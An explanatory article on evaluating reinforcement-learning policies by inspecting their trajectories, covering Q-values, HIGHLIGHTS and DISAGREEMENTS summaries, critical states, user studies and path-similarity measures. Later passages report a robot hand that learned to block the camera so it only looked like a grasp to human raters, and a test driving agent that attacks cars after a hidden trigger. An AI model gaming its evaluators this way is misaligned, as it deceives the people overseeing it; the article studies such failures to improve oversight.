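# Judging a learned policy by inspecting its trajectories: what the paths show about safety and interpretability

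## What a trajectory records and what people conclude from it

Trajectory inspection means judging an automated agent from records of what it did. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car, or a program that plays a video game or recommends drug doses. An engineer, a regulator or a specialist in the field replays the agent's runs or plots them on a map, often beside those of a trusted human. The practice matters most for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Nobody wrote down the rule such an agent follows, and the rule is usually stored in a neural network that people cannot read.

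### The basic terms, with one robot

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, uses the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans. At each step the robot can search for a can, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base to recharge. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot.

The **state** is the part of the current situation that matters to the choice, here whether the battery is high or low. The **actions** are searching, waiting and recharging. The **reward** is a number that the designer attaches to what happens, here one point for each can and a penalty for a rescue. The robot's **policy** is the rule that gives its action in each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A policy can also give probabilities, such as searching nine times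 in ten. With two battery levels, the whole policy fits on one line. For a car that steers by camera, the states are images and the policy is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation with many numerical settings, called weights, that training adjusts to increase the total reward.

A **Q-value** is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. Suppose the can-collecting robot follows the one-line rule above, its battery is low, and two steps remain in its shift. A search brings in two cans and a wait brings in one, with each can worth a point. A search on a low battery has an even chance of ending in a rescue, which loses three points and ends the shift. Recharging earns nothing now but allows a search on the last step, so its Q-value is 2. Waiting earns one point, after which the rule sends the robot to recharge,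 so its Q-value is 1. Searching earns two points half the time and loses three the other half, so its Q-value is −0.5.

A **trajectory**, or path, is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run, such as low, recharge, high, search. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial for newcomers, gives "rollout" as a synonym. It is useful to reserve **rollout** for a trajectory produced when the policy acts, in the real environment or in a simulation, which makes a recording of a human driver a trajectory but not a rollout.

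A trajectory records the action the policy took, but not the Q-values of the other actions or the probabilities from which the policy sampled. The record may also differ from what the policy observed. OpenAI distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from an observation, which may omit part of it. For example, a replay from above can show a pedestrian who was hidden from the car's cameras by a van, and a viewer who forgets this will judge the car's action using information the policy didn't have.

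OpenAI also gives the probability that a policy π produces a particular path τ:

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of starting in the first recorded state. Each step contributes the probability that the policy picks the recorded action and the probability that the environment then moves to the recorded next state. Only the π term depends on the policy. A robot that starts every run beside its charger in a quiet office may produce tidy paths even under a poor policy, and those paths will change when the office fills up, even though the policy stays the same.

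### Where expert trajectories come from

Inspectors often compare a policy's path with an **expert trajectory**, a path that a trusted human or reference controller produced on the same task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the most direct way to get one, in which a person steers the robot or simulated character by keyboard or joystick while software records each state and the action the person chose. The expert can also be a scripted controller, which follows hand-written rules, or a previously trained policy. In every case, the record contains the expert's choices but not the reasoning behind them.

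Researchers sometimes train an agent on the true reward to serve as the expert because no human could. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tests methods that infer unstated rules from expert behaviour. Human drivers keep to an implicit speed limit and minimum gap, but these vary with traffic, weather and social norms, and nobody knows their exact values. Recordings of real drivers therefore could not show whether a method had recovered the right limits. The researchers instead wrote known limits into simulated environments, trained agents to earn reward within them, and used those agents' runs as the expert data.

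Inspectors should look for two features of this procedure in other collections. First, the software checked each run for broken limits and flagged violations so that researchers could exclude those runs. A collection filtered this way shows fewer violations than the agent actually commits. Second, Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that the remaining paths earn the most reward possible. Other collections are even more mixed. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from demonstrations, includes datasets whose "experts" range from high to low performers. Because "expert" refers to a role in a comparison, inspectors need to check the level of skill each time.

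### Three conclusions from a good-looking path

Someone who has watched a dozen tidy runs may conclude that the policy did well in those runs, that it is safe where people will use it, or that we understand how it makes decisions. People easily move from one of these conclusions to another, but each needs its own evidence.

Viewers can conclude that **the policy did well in these runs** only if the record is complete, the policy chose the actions itself (no safety driver took the wheel halfway), and their standard covers everything that matters in the task. A plot of the can robot's route, for example, does not show how many people had to jump out of its way. When these conditions hold, careful watching is a good way to settle the question, because the claim is only about the runs on the screen.

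An inspector needs to know how the runs were chosen before concluding even that "the policy generally does well." In Santana's example, three paths lead from a state, with total rewards of 5, 10 and −5. In 100 runs, one policy takes them 10, 30 and 60 times, for an average reward of 0.5. Another takes them 20, 70 and 10 times, for an average of 7.5. Both policies sometimes take the 10-reward path, so an inspector who sees only that path cannot tell which policy is better.

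**The policy is safe where people will use it.** This claim is about future runs. To support it, evaluators must agree on what counts as harm and use a **test distribution** (the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the inspected runs come) that resembles the place of use, including its rare situations. They also need enough runs to have a fair chance of seeing a rare failure.

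Resemblance is hard to ensure because no one can list every situation in advance. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) point out that even a very experienced driver may never have met or considered many of the states a self-driving car could face, such as a child running out after a ball or a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Deploying a policy can also change the situations it meets. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that actions taken on a model's output may alter the environment and so undermine the model's later predictions. For example, office workers who get used to the can robot might start leaving their cans at the top of the stairs, where it has never driven.

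To claim that **we understand how the policy decides**, we need to state its rule, and that rule must correctly predict what the policy does in situations we haven't already watched. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, test this by showing a person some of a policy's states and actions, then asking what the policy does in states the person hasn't seen. They consider that the person may infer the agent's goal and work out how to reach it, or may recall a similar situation and copy the action from there. Either method can give a wrong answer even when the person has observed the paths accurately, because different goals can fit the same paths and because two situations may be alike in a respect that the policy ignores.

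Two versions of the can-collecting robot can leave identical records while following different rules. One recharges when its battery is low, and the other recharges at every third step, whatever the battery level. If the battery happens to run low just before every third step, their records match, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that both robots recharge because the battery is low. With an older battery that drains faster, the second robot would run out of power between recharges and be stranded in a corridor.

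How well people understand a policy is also separate from how safe it is. Someone who knows that a robot's rule is "always search" understands the rule completely, and can therefore predict that the robot will need rescuing. A robot in a locked room with no stairs may be quite safe to run even if nobody knows how its network works.

### Readable behaviour and interpretable policies

When people conclude that they understand a policy because its behaviour looks right, much of the confusion comes from the word "interpretable". Writers on robotics and planning apply it to behaviour, while writers on machine learning apply it to models. **Readable behaviour** is behaviour that an observer can follow and find sensible, whatever produces it. An **interpretable policy** is one whose decision rule a person can understand well enough to predict what it will do in new situations.

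Readability depends on the observer as much as on the agent. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sort the robotics literature into three notions, all of which refer to what an observer expects:

- *Explicable* behaviour is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal.
- *Predictable* behaviour leaves little doubt about how the agent will carry on towards that goal.
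- *Legible* behaviour leaves little doubt about which goal the agent is pursuing.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) quantifies the same notions. It measures explicability as a distance between the agent's plan and the nearest plan the observer expected, and legibility as the probability the observer assigns to the agent's real goal after seeing the first part of the path.

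A sound plan can score badly on such measures. Chakraborti and colleagues draw a robot with an arm sticking out to one side. The straight route to the goal runs close to a wall that the arm might hit, so a longer route is better. An observer who has not thought about the arm finds the longer route inexplicable. The opposite error is also possible, since an agent may follow exactly the path the observer expected while pursuing a further goal that the observer doesn't know about.

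The usual test of an interpretable policy is what Lipton calls *simulatability*: a person should be able to take the input and the model's settings and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has no settled definition of interpretability for policies but agrees on this core idea. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, likewise makes the user's ability to predict the model's behaviour the final aim of its definition. Working through the calculation requires more than predicting behaviour, since a regular passenger can often predict what a driver will do on the usual road without knowing how the driver decides.

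A neural network that drives in an ordinary way has readable behaviour without being an interpretable policy. Passengers can see it keep to its lane, slow for bends and stop at red lights, but neither they nor an engineer could follow by hand the arithmetic that turns camera pixels into a steering angle. Lipton's remarks on human decision-makers suggest much the same of human drivers, who can explain their actions but whose explanations are unlikely to describe how their brains produced them.

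The opposite case is a short decision tree, a policy made of a few yes-or-no questions, whose runs look odd. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. A tree with one question solves it by pushing right if the car is moving right and left otherwise. Anyone can memorise this policy and apply it to any position and speed. Yet a viewer who doesn't know the engine is weak will see the car drive away from its goal, turn, fall short, and drive away again, and might well report a fault.

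Kohler and colleagues print a slightly longer policy for the same exercise, which readers can check by hand just as easily. It computes scores for pushing left, coasting and pushing right from the car's position and speed, then takes the action with the highest score. When the car is at position −0.5 and rolling left at a speed of 0.02, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27. The score for pushing left is highest, so the car pushes left, away from the flag.

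A policy's format alone does not make it interpretable. Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes reading a whole model from tracing a single decision through it, and a large tree may be easy to trace but hopeless to read in full. The questions in the tree must also mean something to the reader. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) separates policies that are interpretable by their form, such as rules, trees and equations, from summaries made up of a policy's state-action sequences. A collection of paths belongs with the summaries, however sensible the paths look.

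### Why people inspect paths at all

Given these gaps, an inspector might prefer to rely on the policy's score or to read the policy itself. Both methods have drawbacks that watching trajectories partly makes up for.

A score reduces a whole run to one number. Two can-collecting robots may both bring in twenty cans, one by touring the desks and the other by tipping over the recycling bin and picking up what falls out. Anyone who looks at their paths can tell them apart, even though their totals match. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a way to generate varied demonstrations of a policy, relies on this argument for studying behaviour as well as rewards and outcomes.

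The score may also measure the wrong thing, because nobody could specify the right one. Lipton attributes the demand for interpretation to a mismatch between a model's formal objective and its real consequences in use. In his hiring example, an employer wants productivity as well as ethical and legal conduct, but can easily put only productivity into a formula. Human drivers' unwritten speed limits and gaps are similarly hard to specify. People who could never have specified the reward may still recognise a bad result, but they judge it against their own expectations, so they would also reject the robot with the protruding arm.

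Experts who cannot read a network's weights can still judge its trajectories. Looking at a sequence of situations and actions from their own field, a doctor can notice a dose that comes too late, and a driving instructor can notice a gap that is too small. Amir and colleagues recommend showing people an agent's actual behaviour in chosen scenarios rather than its underlying decision model, to help them decide which of several agents to use, how much autonomy to grant one, whether to approve its strategy, or how a surgeon should work alongside a surgical robot. They add that such a display must be short enough for a person to take in, while an agent could meet far too many situations to show them all, so somebody has to choose which paths the expert will see.

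## Choosing which trajectories to look at

An agent can produce more trajectories in a week than anyone will watch. Inspectors therefore see a small selection, and two selections from the same policy can lead to opposite conclusions. They can take the first runs, a random sample, the worst runs, the moments when the choice of action mattered most, a varied set, or the situations in which two policies act differently. Clinical reviewers sometimes pick patients whose treatment or outcome was surprising. Inspectors should choose their selection rule before they start watching and report it with their findings, so that readers can tell whether five good clips came from five runs or from five hundred.

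### First runs and random runs

The easiest choice is to switch the agent on and watch until time runs out. This is a good way to check that the recording works and to see how the agent starts a task, but it shows little of what happens later. If the can-collecting robot begins each shift with a full battery, someone who watches the first few minutes won't see it decide whether to recharge.

A random sample shows what the policy usually does. If an inspector draws whole runs at random from a long record, the share that go well is a fair estimate of the share in the whole record. But most of the sample will show ordinary situations. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Random clips would mostly show the car standing still, and a viewer might get bored and stop watching before the clip in which somebody steps into the road.

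### The worst runs

An inspector can find out how badly a policy behaves by sampling many runs, ranking them and looking at the worst. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, do this for SPICE, a method meant to keep an agent safe while it learns. Before each action, SPICE uses a learned model of the environment to predict a few steps ahead. If the policy's proposed action looks dangerous, SPICE substitutes the closest action that looks safe.

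In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target area without entering a forbidden one. After 300 training episodes (practice runs), the researchers sampled 100 trajectories from SPICE and 100 from each of two other methods, then plotted only the worst path from each set. The plotted path was safe for SPICE and unsafe for both other methods.

If the ranking measures the harm that matters and the worst of 100 runs is safe, the other 99 are safe too, so an inspector needs to look at only one. The ranking itself still needs checking. If an inspector ranked runs by reward alone, a run in which a robot tipped over the recycling bin to collect its cans would appear among the best.

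A worst-run plot also doesn't show how often the policy fails. It can look the same whether 1 run in 100 is bad or 60 are. Printing the number of bad runs beside the plot would supply this information. The plot also shows the policy only at the moment of sampling. Anderson and colleagues also counted violations over all of training, and SPICE had some on eight of the ten tasks. On one obstacle task it had 2, compared with 708 and 124 for the other methods. On another it had 1,861, slightly more than the 1,773 for one of the other methods.

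Sampling finds only the failures that turn up by chance, which is why some evaluators search deliberately for situations that make a policy fail.

### Critical states and the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Most decisions in a run have little effect on the outcome. A car on an empty motorway can speed up or slow down a little and still arrive at about the same time. A **critical state** is one in which the choice of action greatly affects the outcome, such as when the car in front brakes hard. Showing people these states focuses their limited time on the decisions with the most at stake.

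HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir developed, finds such moments and turns them into a short video. It scores each state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values available there:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The algorithm then works as follows, with the settings from the researchers' experiments:

1. It runs the agent in a simulation and keeps a rolling record of the last 40 states and actions.
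2. At each new state, it computes the importance I(s).
3. It considers the state for the summary only if 50 states have passed since it last chose one, so that clips do not overlap.
4. If the summary holds fewer than five clips, it adds the state. If the summary is full, it adds the state only if its importance is greater than that of the least important clip, which it then drops.
5. It lets the agent act for ten more steps and saves the rolling record as the clip. The viewer sees the 29 steps that led up to the chosen state, the state itself and the ten steps after it.
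6. It continues in this way through 50 simulated games.

Because of the 50-state gap, the algorithm will skip a very important state if it comes soon after a moderately important one. Despite the name, Amir and Amir want their summaries to include the agent's failures as well as its successes, though they compare the clips with the videos that sports scouts put together.

If the most important moments all look alike, the summary will show the same kind of event five times. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV deals with this by changing the comparison in step 4. It finds the clip in the summary that is most similar to the new state, and replaces that clip only if the new state is more important. This requires a measure of distance between states.

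Suppose a summary of a Pac-Man agent has room for five clips and already holds four narrow escapes from ghosts, each with importance 80 or more, and one clip of the agent eating a power pellet, with importance 40. The agent then meets another ghost, in a state with importance 60. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the pellet clip with the new encounter, because 60 is more than 40. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new encounter with a similar ghost clip instead, and keeps the summary unchanged because the new encounter is less important.

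### How the formula changes what the viewer sees

Other researchers measure importance differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don’t Think So*, use a version of HIGHLIGHTS that takes the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold t:

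maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

These formulas can disagree sharply. A car coming up behind a stopped lorry might have Q-values of 10 for passing on the left, 9.8 for passing on the right and −50 for driving straight on. At a later junction, its three possible roads might have Q-values of 10, 4 and 3.

| Measure of importance | Lorry (10, 9.8, −50) | Junction (10, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Max − min | 60 | 7 |
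| Best − second best | 0.2 | 6 |
| Max − mean | about 20 | about 4.3 |

If the summary has room for only one clip, it shows the lorry under max − min or max − mean, and the junction under best − second best. An inspector worried about crashes would want to see the lorry. One who wants to know which roads the car prefers would learn more from the junction, because the car has two almost equally good ways round the lorry.

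Max − min has a weakness when there are many possible actions, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. A driver on a motorway could almost always swerve into the barrier, so nearly every state has a terrible option that no competent policy would take. Max − mean is less sensitive to one terrible action, but it depends on how many harmless actions are available. If the car had ten actions worth 9.8 instead of one, the gap at the lorry would fall from about 20 to about 5, although driving straight on would be just as bad.

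Huang and colleagues also give a definition that does not use Q-values. It relies on **entropy**, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold, meaning that the policy puts most of its probability on one or a few actions. With three actions, entropy runs from 0, when the policy always takes the same action, to about 1.10, when it takes all three equally often. At the lorry, a policy that always passes on the left has an entropy of 0, and one that passes on the left or right equally often has an entropy of about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, this state would be critical only for the first policy, although driving straight on would be equally disastrous for both.

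Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in each state, which would make every state critical by this definition. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness, so that the policy acts randomly where the choice matters little. Even then, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy without varying its behaviour. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at a maximum, a policy can vary its commands widely above that limit and still turn the wheel by the same amount each time.

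### Whether viewers could pick the better Pac-Man agent

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents. The clips were selected by HIGHLIGHTS, taken from the start of the agent's play, or picked at random.

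In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if 60 people in 100 chose correctly with the weaker summary, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise that to about 78, and one of 12.09 to about 95. HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than opening clips for every pair of agents, but significantly better than random clips only when participants compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one.

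Opening clips misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the best agent's play as risky, and one expected its "risky turns" to end its game first. Amir and Amir suggest that this agent took more risks early on. The opening clips didn't show viewers that it went on to score the most.

A second experiment, with 48 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Both algorithms beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 and 5.15. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest comparison, between the 200-game and 400-game agents, where the odds ratio was 4.2. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weaker agent included a clip of Pac-Man being eaten, which many participants mentioned when explaining their choice.

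Participants were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. This was true in the first experiment when they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, and again in the second experiment. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is enough because they do not know what it left out. An inspector's feeling of having seen enough is therefore weak evidence that the selection was adequate.

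These are good results for choosing between agents that differ in skill, but they do not show that viewers could have judged whether any of the three agents was safe or predicted its next move.

### Whether viewers notice a wrong or missing critical state

Huang and colleagues wanted people to use critical states to decide whether to trust a policy. Their method shows a person the states that the policy treats as critical and the action it takes in each. The person may notice a wrong action, a state that doesn't belong on the list, or a missing one. For example, a car's policy might treat an empty pedestrian crossing as critical but not a person crossing elsewhere.

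The researchers first used Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, to test whether people notice such problems. They divided 72 participants into six groups. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, each with at most one error, and the sixth only read that the policy wins 95% of its games. Participants rated how much they trusted the policy, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They also said in which states they would take control from it.

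A wrong action lowered trust sharply, and all three ratings differed significantly from those for the correct set. The ratings barely changed when the set left out a critical state or included one that was not really critical. People who saw these errors tended to take control somewhat more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set also took control in the critical states, where the policy did not need their help.

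Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Viewers also have trouble noticing that something is missing from a list. Inspectors can write down the situations that matter before they watch anything, then check which ones never appear.

In a second study, with 60 participants, the researchers used two neural-network policies that steered a car through slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000, and they crashed on average once every 700 and 640 timesteps, respectively. The rates were close, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. To choose which states to show, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 timesteps, took the most critical tenth of the states, sorted these into ten groups of similar states, and kept the most critical state from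 each group.

One group of participants saw these ten critical states for each policy, another saw random states, and a third watched a one-minute rollout. Those who saw critical states said they would take control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. In the other two groups, answers did not differ significantly between the policies.

The ratings gave less support for showing people critical states. People who saw them tended to rate the better policy higher on all five questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for the question about whether they agreed with the policy on which states were critical. It was not significant for the question about trust. The study supports using critical states to judge when a person should step in, but gives only weak evidence that they improve people's stated trust.

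People who saw critical states were also less likely to take control from either policy, including the one that failed in simple traffic. Huang and colleagues count this as a benefit, since critical states both built trust and helped people tell the policies apart. It is also a reason for safety inspectors to be cautious, because a well-chosen set of clips can make people less wary of a policy whether or not the policy is safe.

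### A varied set

The Pac-Man results suggest that variety helps, but the kind of variety matters. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 ways of choosing clips of agents playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs. They recruited 82 participants and analysed answers from 77. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious. A third had received such a large penalty for falling into the river during training that it never reached the far bank.

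Participants rated how likely each agent was to reach advanced levels and how much help it needed. The researchers compared the pattern of ratings across the three agents with their actual results, using a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible mismatch. Clips of situations the agents met often scored 0.00 on reaching advanced levels but 0.73 on needing help. Clips of rare situations scored 0.92 and 0.03, respectively. A summary with half of each scored 0.06 on both.

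Clips chosen only from good moments or only from bad ones could also mislead. When participants saw only the situations an agent valued least, they underestimated the best agent and thought all three had similar problems. A more varied summary, with one clip of each of six types, also led to poor judgements and to the lowest average confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused people, and note that half of its clips showed rare situations or ones in which the agent was unsure what to do.

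No selection of clips helped people see the fault in the agent that avoided the river. They thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was that it would not jump onto the logs. Its behaviour was so limited that all the clips looked much the same. An inspector who suspects this kind of fault may have to change the situation, for example by starting the frog on a log.

The best set of examples also depends on how the viewer generalises from them. People may work out the agent's goal, or may expect it to repeat what it did in a similar situation. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) simulated both kinds of viewer and found that each predicted the policy best from examples chosen for it. In a simple grid world, examples chosen for one kind worked badly for the other, while in Pac-Man and a simulator of HIV treatment some sets worked reasonably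 well for both. The study did not test human viewers, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that one summary will suit everyone.

### Where two policies disagree

Someone choosing between two good policies may learn little from a separate video summary of each. Both policies may treat the same moments as critical and act the same way in them, so the videos look alike even if the policies differ elsewhere. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm searches for those differences directly.

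The algorithm lets one agent, the leader, play the game and checks which action the other agent would choose in each state. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over in a copy of the game for a few steps so that the viewer can see where its choice leads. The algorithm then returns to the point of disagreement and continues to follow the leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.

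Two agents may disagree thousands of times, often about nothing important. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and both may end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank each disagreement by where the two paths end after the same number of steps, h:

Importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L is the state the leader reaches after h steps, and s_D is the state the other agent reaches. V estimates how good a state is by adding the two agents' highest Q-values there. Because the agents may use different scales, the algorithm first rescales each one's Q-values to run from 0 to 1.

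In one study, 74 participants tried to identify the better of two Frogger agents. The three agents used in the study averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. A single clip seems to have caused many of the HIGHLIGHTS group's mistakes. It showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, and viewers concluded that the agent was indecisive.

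A second study had more mixed results. Its 45 participants judged the habits of driving agents, such as whether one prioritized speed or keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. It did worse on one question about another pair, though not significantly. Neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

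Looking at trajectories where two policies disagree is a good way to choose between them or to see what changed after retraining, but it will not reveal a fault they share. If two cars ignore the same stop sign, the algorithm finds no disagreement there, so the viewer never sees the mistake.

### User studies from 2025

Critical states are still used, and Saulières lists them among the main ways of summarising a policy. Two user studies from 2025 used HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, but neither repeated the tests against opening or random clips.

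Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries written by a language model. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats on any of three questions. On one question, participants who read the text were still significantly more confident than those who watched the videos, which fits the Pac-Man finding that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

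*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gave people a harder task, which was to find out what triggers a change in a driving agent's behaviour. In one version, the agent drives normally until the trigger and then tries to hit other cars. Eight people used the interactive tool ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS. The study mainly examined how people use ASQ-IT, and its groups are too small to overturn the earlier results. Inspectors could still usefully borrow the task, because it tests whether viewers can find a fault, not just rank two agents.

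### When the policy affects what the inspector sees

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so it can miss the states that the agent misjudges. Suppose a car has never learned that a child near the kerb might run into the road. It may give Q-values of 10 to keeping its speed, 9.9 to braking and 9.9 to moving over. Every Q-value formula above then gives the state an importance close to zero, and the summary leaves the clip out. If keeping its speed really has a value of −50, this is one of the most important states in the record.

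Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and they propose combining importance scores from several agents. This helps only if at least one of the agents has learned about the danger. Inspectors can also add situations from their own list and include some random runs, since neither depends on the agent's estimates. The Pong study suggests inspectors should not rely on viewers to notice what is missing.

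The camera angle can also mislead viewers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to stop between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

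An inspector could have watched any number of clips from that camera, random or carefully chosen, without discovering the trick. Because people's approval of the clips was the reward, training favoured whatever looked like a grasp from that position. Similar problems have continued since. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems and argues that newer, more capable models can make such failures worse.

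When human viewers have helped train a policy, inspectors should therefore check it with evidence those viewers did not have. For the robot hand, inspectors could use a second camera or check whether the object left the table.

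## Comparing the agent's paths with an expert's

After choosing which of an agent's paths to watch, inspectors often compare them with an expert's. But two paths can be alike in one respect and different in another, and an agent that closely matches an expert by some measure can still crash.

### Ways to measure similarity

The simplest way to compare the two paths is to overlay them on the same axes. This makes large mistakes easy to see, such as a car taking the wrong exit. Whether subtler differences are visible depends on what the axes show. For example, two routes can coincide on a map even if one car drove twice as fast as the other.

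To compute a **point-by-point distance**, the inspector measures how far apart the agent and the expert are at each moment, then takes the average. Driving researchers call this the average displacement error. They also use the final displacement error, which is the distance at the last moment only. Both measures penalise an agent that runs late, even if it follows the expert's route exactly.

Two other measures allow for differences in timing. **Dynamic time warping** pairs up the points of the two paths in order. It can pair one point with several on the other path, so a pause doesn't misalign the points that follow. The result is the smallest total distance between paired points that any such pairing gives. The **Fréchet distance** uses the largest gap instead of the total. The usual illustration is a person walking a dog, each on their own path. Either can slow down or stop, but neither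 can turn back, and the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

Inspectors can also compare decisions by measuring the **rate of agreement on actions**, the share of steps at which the policy picks the expert's action. Steering angles rarely match exactly, so researchers measure the size of the error instead, or check only whether both drivers went left, straight or right. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that averages can mislead here too. Suppose one car's steering alternates between 2 degrees too far left and 2 degrees too far right, while another's is always 2 degrees too far left. The first car wobbles and the second leaves the road, even though their average squared errors are equal.

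The most demanding comparison covers the **whole distribution of visited states**, meaning all the places the agent goes and how often. One method, which Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, use, describes each state by a list of features f(s), such as its closeness to certain landmarks, and adds them up over a run:

μ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ) ]

Here E means the average over runs, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Two policies with the same μ earn the same average reward whenever the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Matching μ gives no evidence about dangers that the features leave out.

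Another method trains a program, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's states from the expert's. If the discriminator does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between the two sets of states.

These measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose an expert drives a robot down a corridor to a lift at 2 metres per step, then waits. The robot's six recorded positions are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8 metres from the start. A second robot, Late, follows the same line but waits one step before setting off. A third, Offset, matches the expert's timing but stays 1 metre to the left of the expert's line.

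| Measure | Late | Offset | Closer to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average point-by-point distance | 1.33 m | 1 m | Offset |
| Dynamic time warping (total) | 0 m | 6 m | Late |
| Fréchet distance | 0 m | 1 m | Late |
| Same action at the same step | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Offset |
| Share of time spent in different places | 1/6 | all | Late |

Which robot is better depends on the building. If the lift doors close on a timer, Late may miss the lift. If a staircase lies to the left of the expert's path, Offset may fall down it even though its every action matches the expert's. Inspectors therefore need to decide which differences matter before they choose a measure.

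### The fast-jet study

Plots can show things that scores miss, and vice versa. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, used both to assess agents flying a simulated fast jet. No human pilots took part. The researchers wrote a reward function for each of three tasks and compared the agents with a reference agent that planned its flight using this true reward.

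The other agents planned with a learned reward. To produce it, a program that knew the true reward made 1,000 comparisons between pairs of flights, picking the better one each time. The researchers then fitted either a neural network or a **reward tree** to these choices. A reward tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the jet is below a certain altitude, that leads to a reward for that moment. The trees had around 20 endpoints, few enough for a person to read. Someone who reads the tree can learn what the agent's planner is maximising, but not which manoeuvres it will choose.

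**Regret** is the reward lost by using one policy instead of a better one. Bewley and colleagues scaled it so that they could compare tasks:

regret ratio = (reference's average reward − agent's average reward) / (reference's average reward − random policy's average reward)

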